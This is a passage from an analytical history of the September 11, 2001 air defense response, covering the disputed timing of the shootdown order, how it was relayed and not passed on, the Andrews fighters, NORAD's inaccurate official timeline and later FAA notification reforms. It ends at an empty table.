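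Other evidence suggests that people were discussing a shootdown before 10:10. At some point after 10:03, Clarke told the White House video conference that officials were asking the president for authority to shoot. This fits Rice's timing but counts against Cheney's statement that Bush had approved before 10:00. Recordings in Kara's *9-11: The Andrews Fighters* show that at 10:05 the control tower at Andrews Air Force Base, just outside Washington, began warning pilots to stay out of the capital's airspace or be shot down. These warnings are weaker evidence, because the tower may have been passing on a Secret Service precaution rather than a decision by the president. In another essay, Kara connects early Secret Service messages about shooting to preparations for Air Force One's return, because the plane flew toward Washington until 10:10.

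Notes taken at the time are evidence against an earlier call. Lynne Cheney and Libby were both taking notes in the shelter, and neither recorded one. The Commission also found no record of one in the switchboard logs, the Secret Service and Situation Room logs, or four logs from the White House Military Office, but it said these sources were incomplete. On Air Force One, the president's press secretary, Ari Fleischer, first noted a shootdown authorization at 10:20, when Bush told him that he had given one.

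Joshua Bolten, the deputy White House chief of staff, was at the same table as Cheney. After the second request, he waited for what he called "a quiet moment" and suggested that Cheney contact the president and confirm the order. Bolten said he had not heard Cheney and Bush discuss the subject before and wanted to make sure Bush knew. Cheney called at 10:18, and Bush confirmed the order in a two-minute conversation.

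Bush also spoke to Rumsfeld shortly after 10:00. Nobody could recall much about the conversation, but the Commission concluded that the two did not discuss shootdown authority. If Bush had just approved shooting down airliners, it is odd that he did not mention it to the secretary of defense.

Some commissioners and staff were convinced that Cheney had acted alone, Vanity Fair reported, and the final report stopped just short of saying so. Lee Hamilton, the Commission's vice chair, told reporters that the only evidence for the call was the word of Bush and Cheney, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets*. He overstated this, because Rice and the military aide had also supported the account. But all four worked in the same White House, and Bush and Cheney had agreed to be interviewed only together, as Florida Bulldog (2022) noted. The commissioners therefore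 could not hear either man's account without the other present.

The memoirs do not settle the matter. In *Decision Points* (2010), in a passage Kara quotes, Bush writes that Cheney called back "a few minutes later" from the shelter about an unresponsive plane. That implies an earlier call, but Bush published it nine years after the attacks, when the dispute was well known. Cheney at least gave his public account in the week of the attacks, when he said on television that Bush had made the decision and that he himself had "wholeheartedly concurred", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney: President OK'd plane shootdown*.

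A remark Cheney made later that morning supports both readings. At 10:44 he said that a decision to raise the military's alert level to DEFCON 3 had to go to the president first. Kara finds it odd that he had not taken the same position on shooting down airliners. The writers Anthony Summers and Robbyn Swan conclude nearly the opposite, that a man so careful about the alert level would arguably have wanted Bush's approval for a shootdown too.

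A call soon after 10:00 seems slightly more likely than not, mainly because of Rice's account. Bush had endorsed the order by 10:20, at most ten minutes after Cheney first gave it. "Look, he didn't give orders without my permission," Bush told the commissioners.

The timing of the approval affects whether the order was lawful, but it made no difference to what happened in the air, since all four planes had crashed before Cheney gave the order. Farmer argues in *The Ground Truth* that Bush and other senior officials were mostly irrelevant during the hijackings and that commanders on the ground made the decisions, according to a review quoted in emptywheel's *FAA and NORAD Changed Records to Accord with Cheney Lies* (2009). This is fair as far as the shootdown order goes.

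### Why the order needed Bush or Rumsfeld

Orders to use force normally go from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the commander in charge of the forces, who on September 11 was Eberhart at NORAD. The Daily Beast (2011) places the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff between the secretary and the commanders, but the chairman passes orders on and does not command troops. The vice president is not in this chain, so Cheney could relay a decision by Bush but could not make one.

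The Daily Beast reports that in an exercise before the attacks, generals considered a suicide pilot flying a jet toward Washington and concluded that they could shoot it down only on an "executive" order. Bush and Cheney both told the Commission that before September 11 nobody in the Defense Department had authority to shoot down a hijacked plane.

Rumsfeld could have given the order himself, but he was out of reach for much of the morning. He went from the Pentagon parking lot to his office, where he spoke briefly to Bush, and then to a conference suite to join the White House video conference. He reached the NMCC shortly before 10:30. Bush told the Commission he was very frustrated that he had tried to reach Rumsfeld by telephone and for a time nobody could find him.

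Cheney's staff in the shelter therefore bypassed Rumsfeld and passed the order directly to the NMCC. By the time Rumsfeld arrived there, it had been circulating on the Pentagon's conference call for over ten minutes. Bypassing the secretary probably saved time, but it also left out the official whose job included turning a president's decision into instructions that commanders could use. Cheney said in 2004 that the arrangement had been unusual and that it was better for the president to deal directly with the secretary of defense.

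### An order that changed on the way down

Between 10:14 and 10:19, a lieutenant colonel at the White House told the NMCC several times that the vice president had cleared fighters to engage. The order reached NEADS at 10:31. The Commission could not find out how it had been passed along within NORAD. Eberhart could not explain it because he had been traveling from his office to NORAD's operations center in Cheyenne Mountain, about half an hour away. He said the order had already gone down the chain of command by the time he arrived.

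The conditions for shooting were different each time someone passed the order on.

| Time | From | To | What pilots could shoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10–10:18 | Cheney | Military aide | The plane approaching Washington |
| 10:14–10:19 | White House lieutenant colonel | NMCC | Inbound aircraft, if the fighters could verify that hijackers had them |
| 10:31 | Arnold | NEADS | "Tracks of interest" that did not respond |
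| 10:33 | Stephen Hadley, deputy national security adviser | Pentagon conference call | A plane flying low, five miles out |
| By 10:42 | Secret Service agent | Fighter wing at Andrews | Any aircraft that threatened the Capitol |

A fighter pilot would have had great trouble meeting the condition that the White House gave the NMCC. A pilot can see an airliner's markings and whether it obeys signals, but usually cannot see who is flying it. Only the FAA was likely to have that information, and its representative on the Pentagon's call did not know.

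Arnold's version, sent over NORAD's instant messaging system, required a failure to respond rather than proof of a hijacking. Pilots could apply that test more easily, but an innocent plane with a broken radio might also fail to respond. The phrase "tracks of interest" was no safer. Kara's *Current News* reproduces the list of planes that NEADS was concerned about as of 10:07, and none of its seven entries was a plane that anyone should have shot down. Four were the hijacked airliners, all of which had crashed. The fifth was American 11 again, from the false report that it was still flying. The others were Delta 1989 and the supposed hijacking from Canada.

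### What NEADS did with the message

Shortly after 10:10, Nasypany at NEADS had already told the pilots over Washington that they had "negative clearance to shoot" and instructed them to identify aircraft by model and tail markings. According to the Commission, he did not know that United 93 had been heading for Washington or that it had crashed.

He was responding to a different aircraft. NEADS had seen an unidentified target over the White House and sent the Langley fighters to intercept it. The target turned out to be one of those fighters, according to Kara. If the pilots had already had permission to shoot, they would have had it while chasing one of their own planes. They would very probably have recognized an F-16 before firing, but the episode shows how little NEADS could tell from its screens.

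Arnold's message arrived 21 minutes later. A tape from 10:32 records a leader on the operations floor telling the controllers to read it and saying they could shoot down aircraft that did not respond. The controllers acknowledged, but when the leader began to describe a plane that refused to turn away, they replied that the director of operations "is saying no." The leader asked whether they had a conflicting instruction. "Right now no, but—" one controller answered, and the leader repeated that the vice president had cleared them to shoot.

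Nobody passed the order to the fighters over Washington or New York. Marr told the Commission that he did not understand its ramifications. Nasypany and the senior weapons director, James Fox, said they were unsure how the pilots would, or should, proceed. The Langley pilots received orders only to identify aircraft by type and tail.

Marr had earlier told ABC News that "we of course passed [the authorization] on to the pilots", according to *Sliney and Mineta* (2023). Members of the Commission's staff replied that the tapes they had subpoenaed showed this had not happened. Marr's later admission is more believable because it agrees with the tapes and reflects badly on him.

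The three officers' difficulty was practical, because the message did not specify who would decide that a plane was hostile, what warnings a pilot had to give first, or whether to fire over a city. The military calls such instructions rules of engagement, and there were none for this situation. The vice president was outside the chain of command, but that does not seem to have been the obstacle. None of the officers gave it as a reason, and on the tape the floor leader cites Cheney's name to persuade the controllers.

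The Pentagon took hours to write rules of engagement for the pilots. At 11:15 a.m. Rumsfeld told Bush that his department was still refining them so that pilots would better understand when they could shoot, and it did not circulate a written version until after 1:00 p.m. So it seems unfair to blame officers in Rome, New York, for not working out the rules within minutes of reading a one-sentence message.

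Their silence is harder to excuse. If Marr thought the order was unclear, he could have asked Arnold to explain it and told him that the pilots did not have it. He may have raised the problem with Arnold, but word never got back to the White House, where Cheney continued to believe that the pilots had permission to shoot.

### A helicopter five miles from the White House

At about 10:30, a minute or so before Arnold's message went out, people in the shelter began to hear of another hijacked plane, only five to ten miles away. They thought they had a minute or two. Cheney again said that fighters should engage. At 10:33, Hadley told the Pentagon's conference call that he needed to reach Myers and said, "The Vice President's guidance was we need to take them out."

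No news of the plane followed at first. One witness described a plane that drops off the radar and then is "just continually hovering in your imagination." People in the shelter eventually learned that the reported hijacked plane was a medical evacuation helicopter.

Air traffic control tapes show how easily this could happen. At 10:33 a controller at Reagan National Airport reported two unidentified radar echoes, 10 and 14 miles northwest of the city, and asked a colleague to tell the F-16s about them. A National Guard helicopter in the area had just been cleared to return to its base. Three minutes later the controller asked others to clear flights, including medical helicopters, with him before they entered the airspace, so that the fighters would not shoot them down.

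Kara thinks the phantom United 93 also caused the alarm. On the FAA's display of projected paths, the plane "landed" at Reagan National at 10:28. Belger had been reading its positions to Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta, who was in the shelter. The Commission identified the helicopter from a White House log made that day, which is good evidence. The two explanations are compatible, because people expecting a hijacked airliner from the northwest would have been quick to mistake a low-flying helicopter for it.

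If NEADS had relayed Arnold's message at once, the Langley pilots would have received permission to shoot at almost the same moment that the White House was demanding the destruction of a helicopter. They might not have fired, because a pilot close enough to identify the target would have seen that it was not an airliner. But a low, slow helicopter that did not answer a fighter's radio call would have met the message's condition for firing, so the hesitation at NEADS may have prevented the pilots from shooting it down by mistake.

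False alarms continued all day. Cheney counted five reports of hijacked planes, all false. Within about two minutes of Bush's arrival at a base in Nebraska that afternoon, officers asked him for permission to shoot down a flight from Madrid. He told them to follow their rules of engagement. A few minutes later, the officers reported that the plane had landed in Madrid.

### What Cheney told Rumsfeld

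At 10:39 Cheney updated Rumsfeld on the Pentagon's conference call. He said that there had been at least three reports of aircraft approaching Washington and that, "pursuant to the President's instructions", he had authorized fighters to take them out. Rumsfeld asked whom he had given the direction to, and Cheney replied that it had gone out through the White House operations center.

Rumsfeld then asked whether the directive had been transmitted to the aircraft. "Yes, it has," Cheney said. Rumsfeld asked whether a couple of fighters now had those instructions. Cheney confirmed this and said they had "already taken a couple of aircraft out." Rumsfeld answered that the Pentagon could not confirm that, because it knew of one plane down but had no report that a pilot had shot it down.

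Cheney was wrong on both points. The pilots under NORAD's command did not have the order, and nobody had shot anything down. His mistake about United 93 is understandable, because he had ordered fighters to engage a plane and then heard that one was down in Pennsylvania. Bush also thought at first that it had been shot down, according to his memoir as reported by Good Morning America. Cheney's mistake about the pilots was more serious, because he made it in answering the one question that could have exposed the failure. He knew his staff had sent the order to the Pentagon and seems to have assumed it had reached the pilots.

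Rumsfeld told the Commission that he was still getting his bearings when he spoke with Cheney and that his main concern was whether the pilots clearly understood their rules of engagement. He asked the right question but put it to Cheney, who could not have known the answer, even though NORAD was on the same call. Rumsfeld's memoir quotes Cheney's words about the president's instructions, but Mother Jones (2011) said in a piece on the book that there was considerable doubt about when Cheney had received any.

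### The fighters from Andrews

By then a second group of fighters, F-16s from the 113th Wing of the District of Columbia Air National Guard, was taking off from Andrews under a very different order. The wing was not part of NORAD, kept no fighters on alert and had planned only training flights that day.

The wing got involved through a chain of telephone calls that bypassed the Pentagon. Someone at FAA headquarters, which had an open line to the Secret Service, called the FAA's tower at Andrews, and the tower told the wing that the Secret Service wanted fighters in the air. The wing's commander, General David Wherley, then called the Secret Service himself. He reached an agent who was on a second telephone with an agent at the White House, who said he was getting instructions from Cheney.

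Wherley's instructions were to protect the White House and take out any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. He translated this into the military term "weapons free", which leaves the decision to shoot to the pilot, or in this case the lead pilot. He gave that order to the pilots who took off from 10:42 onward. Like NEADS, Wherley had received an order without detailed rules, but he dealt with the uncertainty by giving his pilots full discretion, while NEADS gave its pilots none.

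Major Billy Hutchison was the first Andrews pilot to take off. He had just returned from a training flight to North Carolina and was short of fuel. At 10:37 he told the tower that the commanding general wanted him to take off again immediately because of an aircraft coming up the river. He found only helicopters, flew over the burning Pentagon at 600 feet and landed. Major Marc Sasseville and Heather Penney took off at about 10:42. Sasseville asked the controller for directions to the unidentified plane, but the controller said he did not know of one.

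Six fighters were now over Washington. By Kara's count, the three from Langley had weapons and the codes to authenticate an order but no authority to shoot, while the three from Andrews had the authority but no weapons or codes. Kara may have been wrong to include Hutchison among the pilots with authority, since the Commission says only those who took off from Andrews after him were cleared to fire. An armed pair from Andrews with the same authority did not take off until 11:07.

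The Secret Service knew about the Langley fighters. Its timeline lists F-16s over the city at 10:08, and at about 10:28 it arranged through the controllers at Reagan National to contact their lead pilot. But it kept pressing Andrews to launch. Kara suggests that the Service wanted fighters it could pass shootdown authority to, since it could not give the Langley pilots orders without going through the Defense Department. Kara's other, simpler explanation is that in an emergency the agents turned to the unit they already knew. The agents could easily have had both motives.

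The Commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters or officers in the NMCC knew that morning about the Andrews fighters or their rules of engagement. But at 10:39 a colonel from the Air National Guard called NEADS to say that two fighters from the 113th would soon be airborne. Sergeant Powell, who answered, said they could stay under FAA control for now and asked where the 113th was.

The call did not prevent confusion. At 10:47 NEADS saw an unknown aircraft near the Langley fighters and sent one of them to identify it. It was Sasseville and Penney's flight. Nine minutes later, the Langley pilot reported that he didn't know who they were, but that Washington was handling them and they were "part of the package." Both Andrews jets were transmitting the same transponder code, so NEADS could not tell them apart. At about 11:15 a Langley fighter pointed its targeting radar at one of the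 Andrews jets, and an Andrews pilot told it to stop.

Nobody fired, and Major Dan Caine, who led the armed pair from Andrews, got all the fighters onto one frequency and divided the work among them. But for over half an hour, pilots who could shoot on their own judgment flew in the same airspace as others who did not know who they were. Neither group had been told about the other's orders, which increased the danger.

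When the Commission's chairman, Thomas Kean, asked Bush about the Andrews fighters in 2004, Bush was surprised and had him repeat the words "ordered by the Secret Service?" Bush said he had not known. The final report says Cheney had not known either, though Zelikow's notes, which are not verbatim, record Cheney answering only that there was a lot going on. If Cheney did not know, the agent at the White House may have turned Cheney's general instructions about hijacked planes into orders for a particular wing.

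The Defense Department faxed written rules of engagement to Andrews at 1:45 p.m., about three hours after Wherley's first weapons-free pilots had taken off.

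## Whether the flights could have been stopped, and the inaccurate official timeline

At the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), Commissioner James Thompson asked whether the fighters NORAD had in 2001 could have shot down the three planes that hit their targets if everyone had passed on information and orders perfectly. Eberhart said yes, provided the FAA had called as soon as it knew. The recorded times suggest he was wrong about the two planes that hit New York and too optimistic about the one that hit the Pentagon. United 93 would have been the easiest plane to reach, but the fighter pilots had no permission to shoot.

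### How long the fighters needed

The Otis fighters took off at 8:53, 15 minutes after Boston Center's call at 8:37:52. The Langley fighters took off six minutes after the order and nine minutes after the false report that prompted it, but their pilots had already spent 15 minutes at battle stations. In its press release of September 18, 2001, which Zinser reprinted, NORAD assumed a speed of nine miles a minute, a little below the speed of sound. At that speed, the fighters would then have needed 17 minutes to fly the 153 miles from Otis to New York, or just over 14 minutes to fly the 130 miles from Langley to Washington.

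The table shows estimates of what would have happened if the FAA had called NEADS as soon as it suspected trouble. They assume that crews took as long to launch as they did that day and then flew straight to the city. For United 175 and United 93, they assume the use of fighters that NEADS had already launched to find American 11. The estimates leave out the time needed to find the airliner, identify it and get permission to shoot, so the real margins would have been worse.

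| Flight | Prompt call | Takeoff | Fighters over the city | Airliner's arrival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:40 | 8:57 | 8:46:40 | 10 min late |
| United 175 | 8:53 | 8:53 (actual) | 9:10 | 9:03:11 | 7 min late |
| American 77, when it vanished | 8:56–9:00 | 9:11–9:15 | 9:25–9:29 | 9:37:46 | 8–12 min early |
| American 77, when Herndon feared a hijacking | 9:21 | 9:30 | 9:44 | 9:37:46 | 7 min late |
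| United 93 | 9:34 | 9:30 (actual) | 10:00 (actual) | 10:13–10:23, had it not crashed | 13–23 min early |

### New York: too little time

The Otis fighters needed 32 minutes from the first call to reach New York, and the hijackers held American 11 for only about 33 minutes. To get the fighters there before the crash, Boston Center would have had to call before 8:15, when its controller, Zalewski, knew only that the pilots had not answered him.

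The pilots could have flown faster than sound, covering 15 miles a minute and making the trip in about 10 minutes. Even so, a call at 8:25 would have brought them to New York at 8:50, more than three minutes too late. To get there before American 11, they would also have needed NEADS to order the launch as soon as Boston called, instead of eight minutes later, and they would then have had less than five minutes over the city. More bases would not have helped much either. Eberhart testified that of the alert sites NORAD had lost since the Cold War, only Atlantic City was near the attacks, and that its fighters could not have arrived in time on the notice NORAD got.

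Even if fighter pilots had reached American 11, they probably would not have fired. Eberhart told the commissioners that the military needed to see a hostile act first, because a hijacked airliner in level flight might still land, or its passengers might retake it. The hijackers had committed no such act before American 11's final descent.

A prompt call about United 175 would not have saved the South Tower, because the Otis fighters were only just taking off when Bottiglia first suspected a hijacking. An earlier call about American 11 would have been more useful, because fighters launched after a call at 8:25 would have reached New York six minutes before the second crash. United 175's transponder was still transmitting, so radar operators could have found it. But someone would have had to authorize the pilots to shoot down an airliner over New York when only one plane had crashed and many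 people thought it was an accident. The 9/11 Commission reports that at 8:55 Rice told Bush that a commercial aircraft had hit the tower and "that's all we know right now".

### The Pentagon: no target

The early warning time for American 77 was less useful than it appears. If Indianapolis Center had called NEADS at 8:56, it would have reported a probable crash far west of Washington, and NEADS would have had no reason to send fighters to the capital. A call at 9:21, when Herndon feared a hijacking, would hardly have changed the launch, because Scoggins's false report about American 11, which prompted the launch, reached NEADS in the same minute.

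A better opportunity came at about 9:10, when American 77's echo reappeared on a radar that fed NEADS. If Indianapolis had asked NEADS to look for a missing airliner then, and NEADS had found it, a nine-minute launch would have put the Langley fighters over Washington at about 9:33, four minutes before the crash. That estimate is generous, because the pilots had gone to battle stations only a minute before the echo reappeared. It also assumes that the controllers realized about ten minutes sooner than they did that the plane might not have crashed.

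A pilot could identify the plane quickly once a controller directed him to it. After Dulles controllers noticed the fast-moving radar target at 9:32, controllers at Reagan National sent an unarmed National Guard C-130 cargo plane, which had just taken off for Minnesota, toward it. The C-130's pilot recognized a Boeing 757, tried to follow it, and reported the crash seconds after the impact. If fighters had already been circling over Washington, their pilots could presumably have identified it too, but they would have had less than six minutes to do so, get permission and fire.

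### United 93: no permission

In *9-11: The Battlefield*, Kara argues that the hijackers got inside the government's decision cycle, acting faster than officials could respond. He thinks the defenders gained their only tactical advantage of the morning when the Langley fighters began to patrol over Washington. It would have fallen to those fighters to stop United 93.

NORAD officials consistently maintained that they would have intercepted United 93 if the passengers had not fought back. The 9/11 Commission doubted this. It estimated that the plane could not have reached Washington before 10:13 and would probably have arrived before 10:23. NEADS heard about the hijacking at 10:07. In the 6 to 16 minutes left, it would have had to find the plane, get authority to shoot it down and send the order to the pilots, who would have had to authenticate the order, intercept the plane and fire.

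The estimate that NORAD would have had six minutes to respond to United 93 is too low. The plane crashed 125 miles from Washington at 10:03, and to get there by 10:13 it would have had to fly at about 750 miles an hour, which an airliner cannot do. At 580 miles an hour, its speed when it hit the ground, it would have arrived at about 10:16, giving NORAD at least nine minutes.

The Commission gave three reasons for its doubt: the Langley pilots did not know that the threat came from airliners, NEADS did not have an accurate position for United 93, and the pilots had no authority to shoot. The lack of authority is by far the strongest reason. Cleveland Center had been following the plane and could have helped NEADS find it, and NEADS could have told the pilots about the threat in one sentence. But the shootdown order reached NEADS at 10:31, at least eight minutes after United 93 would probably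 have arrived in Washington, and NEADS did not pass it on to the pilots.

An earlier warning might have brought the shootdown order sooner. The order reached NEADS 29 minutes after the Secret Service's 10:02 warning to the White House shelter. If FAA headquarters had warned the White House at 9:34 and the later steps had taken just as long, the order would have reached NEADS at 10:03, at least ten minutes before United 93 could have reached Washington. But this assumes that Bush and Cheney would have been as easy to reach as they were half an hour later. At 9:34, Bush was about to leave the school, and the Secret Service was about to rush Cheney to the shelter. NEADS would also still have had to relay the order to the pilots.

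Arnold told the 9/11 Commission that he would have used emergency authority to order the shootdown himself. "God help me if I ever had to do this," he added. He said he fully expected presidential approval. The Commission thought it possible but unlikely that NORAD's commanders would have acted without Cheney's authorization. Arnold had scrambled the Otis fighters before getting clearance, which gives his claim some weight, but he testified that he had the power to order a launch, and shooting down an airliner was a far graver step. Eberhart said that he, Arnold and Marr had worried as much about making a mistake as about having to shoot down a hijacked plane.

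### Four inaccurate statements

NORAD's claim that it could have stopped United 93 depended on a timeline in which the FAA had given it plenty of warning. In their monograph on the response, the 9/11 Commission's staff identified four inaccurate government statements.

| What officials said | What the tapes and logs show |
|---|---|
| The FAA told the military at 9:16 that hijackers had United 93 | The hijackers attacked at 9:28, and NEADS heard about it at 10:07 |
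| The FAA told the military at 9:24 that hijackers had American 77 | NEADS heard at 9:34 that the plane was missing, and never that hijackers had it |
| NEADS launched the Langley fighters to meet United 93, American 77 or both | NEADS launched them to meet American 11, which had already crashed |
| The military was tracking United 93 and was ready to intercept it | NEADS never found the plane on radar and was still looking at 10:15 |

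By the official times, the military had 14 minutes' notice of American 77 and 47 minutes' notice of United 93.

On September 15, 2001, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz said on television that the Defense Department had been tracking United 93 and was prepared to shoot it down. The same day, General Paul Weaver, who commanded the Air National Guard, told reporters that nobody had notified his pilots to launch for that flight. "We weren't even close," he said. Weaver was right, but Wolfowitz's version persisted, and Marr later said in an Air Force history that he had received clearance to kill while United 93 was still flying west.

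### How American 11 became American 77

The 9:24 error began with a tail number recorded in NEADS's handwritten log for its mission crew commander. The 9:24 entry read "American Airlines #N334AA hijacked." N334AA was the aircraft flying as American 11. NEADS staff had received the number while trying to identify the plane that was supposedly still heading to Washington.

NORAD's staff apparently took the entry to mean American 77, perhaps because that was the American Airlines plane that did reach Washington. They put 9:24 in the press release of September 18, and Eberhart repeated it to the Senate Armed Services Committee in October.

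The FAA made the same mistake. Zinser found that an FAA executive had prepared the agency's chronology from the NEADS log without checking the tail number. The FAA published the 9:24 time on its website in 2002 and gave it to the Commission in May 2003. It removed the time from the website only in the fall of 2004, after Zinser's office pointed out the error. Both agencies had relied on the same misread entry, so their accounts appeared to confirm each other.

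NORAD could have found the mistake in its own records. At 9:24:39, someone at its headquarters wrote in a chat log that the original hijacked American Airlines flight was heading for Washington and that fighters had launched from Langley. Another NORAD log repeated this at 9:27. The 9/11 Commission's staff found the same information in the records of NEADS, the continental region and the NMCC.

### The time that came back

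NORAD's public affairs office included the 9:16 time in a draft release on September 16, 2001, then replaced it with "N/A". The office said the FAA had reported United 93 over an open line while the two agencies were discussing American 77, but there was no such report. The director of public affairs later told investigators that he had lost confidence in the 9:16 time but could not remember why.

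A likely reason is that someone had found the correct time. Late on September 16, Brigadier General Doug Moore of the continental region emailed NEADS to praise whoever had found information in its "logs and tapes". He asked which center had called about United 93 at 10:08 and who had reported the crash at 10:15. Both times are within a minute of those the Commission later established.

Yet the 9:16 time reappeared in May 2003, when NORAD officers testified to the Commission. Alan Scott, a retired colonel who presented the timeline, said his times came from the logs. In an unpublished letter to The Washington Post, *NORAD's Sudoku Puzzle, a failure to tell the truth* (2006), Kara suggests that Scott misread an entry about another United flight, probably United 175. The Commission's timeline supports this, because it records that New York Center told NEADS at 9:15 that United 175 had been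 the second plane to hit the World Trade Center.

The 9:16 time also helped explain why the Langley fighters had flown east over the ocean, which seemed an odd route to meet American 77. After the hearing, Marr wrote to Scott that he had launched them in case United 93, then flying west, turned back toward Washington. He wrote that it was "easiest to explain" the launch as a response to American 77, because the public would need a long explanation of why he had launched fighters against a plane flying away from its target. Marr may have believed the 9:16 time, since he cited his records for it, but by his own account he preferred a public explanation that he thought was not the real one.

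### What the tapes changed

At the May 2003 hearing, Commissioner Richard Ben-Veniste asked whether NORAD regularly recorded its open lines. "Not to my knowledge," Arnold answered. The Commission's staff later obtained the NEADS tapes by subpoena. Like the logs, the tapes and the FAA's recordings showed that the Langley fighters were launched because of the false report about American 11.

At the June 2004 hearing, Commissioner Jamie Gorelick asked Arnold about his earlier testimony, and he replied, "I was wrong. I was wrong." He said he had not known about the tapes and that the Commission's staff had needed a contractor to get one to play. But Gorelick was holding logs from NORAD's headquarters that recorded the reason for the launch, so the tapes were not needed to learn it. Moore, who worked in Arnold's region, had mentioned tapes in an email five days after the attacks. Somebody in Arnold's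 command therefore knew about them, though this does not prove that Arnold did.

### Carelessness or deception

The false timeline angered some of the people on the 9/11 Commission who had to correct it. Staff members and some commissioners thought that emails and other evidence gave probable cause to believe that military and aviation officials had broken the law by making false statements, according to a Washington Post article that Scoop reposted. JURIST's *9/11 panel weighed asking DOJ to probe false official testimony* (2006) reports that they discussed asking the Justice Department to investigate under the federal false statements statute. In July 2004, a month before it was due to dissolve, the Commission instead referred the matter to the inspectors general of the Defense and Transportation departments.

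Neither inspector general found proof that officials had lied. The Defense Department's report of September 2006, quoted in beSpacific's *DOD IG Review of Inaccurate 9/11 Related Testimony by FAA and DOD*, attributed the inaccuracies to "a lack of capabilities and thoroughness" in reconstructing the response. An earlier report, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Forensic Capabilities and Incident Reporting Related to Air Defense Actions* (2005), found that staff had kept logs by hand and that some of the writing was hard to read. The clocks used for different logs did not always agree. NEADS had recorded its key positions, but its staff had trouble transcribing the tapes. Nobody at NORAD headquarters or the continental region kept records of how they arrived at the times they published.

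Zinser reached a similar conclusion about the FAA. Two officials told him they had left out the time of the United 93 call because they did not believe they had an accurate one. He found this unreasonable, since both the NEADS log and a Cleveland Center transcript gave the time as 10:07. But he saw no reason for them to hide that the FAA had called after United 93 crashed, since they had openly recorded that it also reported United 175 after that plane crashed.

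There is also little evidence that the agencies coordinated their accounts. Commissioner Bob Kerrey suspected that a White House briefing on September 17, 2001, had created pressure for a unified account, which Eberhart denied. Kara reports that the FAA's lead official was in frequent contact with Arnold that week, but that the two agencies could not agree on a timeline. The inspectors general did not establish that the agencies had worked together directly on the chronologies.

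The false times also made the military's response look slower than it was, which is odd if they were meant to protect the military. Kerrey told the generals that they seemed to be "taking a bullet for the FAA." But the false account also hid that NEADS had launched fighters to intercept a plane that no longer existed. Gorelick pointed out that it let senior officials assure the public that the military would have dealt with United 93.

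Kara thinks NORAD's account was wrong because of poor staff work and one early mistake that compounded. He writes that NORAD's staff lied if they had found the real reason for the Langley launch, and otherwise could not have told the truth because they did not know it. His explanation works well for the 9:24 time, which the FAA also got wrong, but less well for 9:16, which NORAD had already rejected. It is weakest on the false report about American 11. Many people at NEADS knew about that report and readily discussed it in interviews, yet neither the FAA nor the Defense Department mentioned it in any public timeline. Leaving it out for more than two years looks like more than a clerical error, even though the inspectors general found no evidence of intent. In 2006, Thomas Kean, the Commission's chairman, called the matter "one of those loose ends that never got tied" and said he still did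 not know why NORAD had given such an account.

### What the wrong record did to learning

The false timeline led investigators to ask the wrong questions. If the military had known about American 77 at 9:24, the obvious problem was its fighters' strange route, and Lehman asked several questions about that route at the May 2003 hearing. The correct times showed that NEADS had not known about American 77 when it launched those fighters, so the more important problem was the FAA's failure to call. Similarly, if NORAD had been ready to shoot down United 93, there was little reason to ask whether the shootdown order had reached the pilots.

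After the attacks, NORAD's officers concentrated on fixing operational weaknesses. This was a sensible priority, since the agencies could start without a perfect timeline. But the officers treated the reconstruction of events as "an additional duty", in the words of the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General. At NEADS, commanders took the historian off collecting records and put him to work with the radars. Without an accurate account, outsiders could not easily judge whether the fixes addressed what had gone wrong.

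Some of the evidence took years to become public. According to Government Executive (2006), the Pentagon gave the NEADS tapes to the journalist Michael Bronner in April 2006, seven months after he asked for them, and Vanity Fair put excerpts on its website that summer. JURIST (2006) reported that the Defense Department inspector general's 2005 report stayed secret until August 2006, when the department released it in response to a request from The New York Times.

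In that report, the inspector general recommended that the Pentagon install standard recording systems in its air defense centers and appoint an independent team to investigate any similar event. The FAA had recorded none of its operations center's telephone lines in 2001. Zinser found that it now recorded most of them and kept the recordings for six months, but only out of habit. He recommended a formal policy for preserving them after a hijacking.

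## How notification was rebuilt after 2001 and where it has failed since

The FAA began rewriting its hijacking rules within two days of the attacks. Its *Air Traffic Orders and Procedures Related to Unlawful Interference (HIJACK) Aboard Aircraft* (2001) is dated September 13. The most important change in the rules that followed is that FAA staff can now tell the military about a suspicious plane without requesting an escort.

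### A line that never closes

After the attacks, the FAA created the Domestic Events Network, a conference call that stays open all the time. Its members are already connected if an attack begins, whereas on September 11 the organizers of three separate calls tried to assemble participants during the attacks. Zinser found that by 2006 NORAD, NEADS, the Department of Homeland Security and the FAA's own facilities were monitoring the network continuously. According to Flying's *Security in the NAS*, it now connects more than 100 agencies.

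The FAA's *Section 4. Supplemental Duties* requires every regional center and every air traffic facility in the Washington area to join a call run by FAA security coordinators. Approach control facilities elsewhere join when a presidential visit or major security event affects their airspace, and any facility without a dedicated line can dial a toll-free number. The coordinators do much of the work that the hijack coordinator was supposed to do in 2001, but they are already on the line, so nobody has to find them first.

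The network works on "a need to share versus a need to know", in the order's words, and members may not use it for classified information. This removes the obstacle that kept the FAA off the Pentagon's call, but classified information has to be sent another way.

The network also carries many routine reports. The FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities* requires staff to use it to report bomb threats, laser pointers aimed at pilots, suspicious drones, international flights that divert and passengers who fall ill. People can stop paying attention to a busy line, as the Pentagon's command center did with the FAA's hijacking call on September 11. But because the line is in constant use, somebody should notice quickly if it stops working.

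Outside agencies must also use the network. If the Secret Service or the FBI makes a security request to an FAA facility, the facility must refer it to the network unless the matter is critical or a life is at stake. The exception is sensible, but it would probably have covered the calls that launched the Andrews fighters without NORAD headquarters' knowledge.

The FAA records the network, but when Zinser checked in 2006, it still did not record the priority lines that the transportation secretary, the FAA administrator and the deputy administrator used, or the lines for classified calls. The hardest delay to explain on September 11 was among executives at FAA headquarters, so a future investigator could face the same gap in the recordings.

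### What controllers must report

Controllers must now report signs that something may be wrong, rather than wait for a pilot to confirm a hijacking. A center's supervisor has to tell the network as soon as possible about any flight on an instrument flight plan that has been out of radio contact for more than five minutes. The same applies if a plane changes its assigned transponder code, leaves its route and refuses to return, or transmits strange background noise. The rules also include a warning that controllers may hear of a hijacking from an airline before they hear from the crew.

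The table applies these rules to the four flights of September 11. It assumes that staff reported each sign as soon as the rules required and that NEADS was listening.

| Flight | Sign | Report due | NEADS first heard | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
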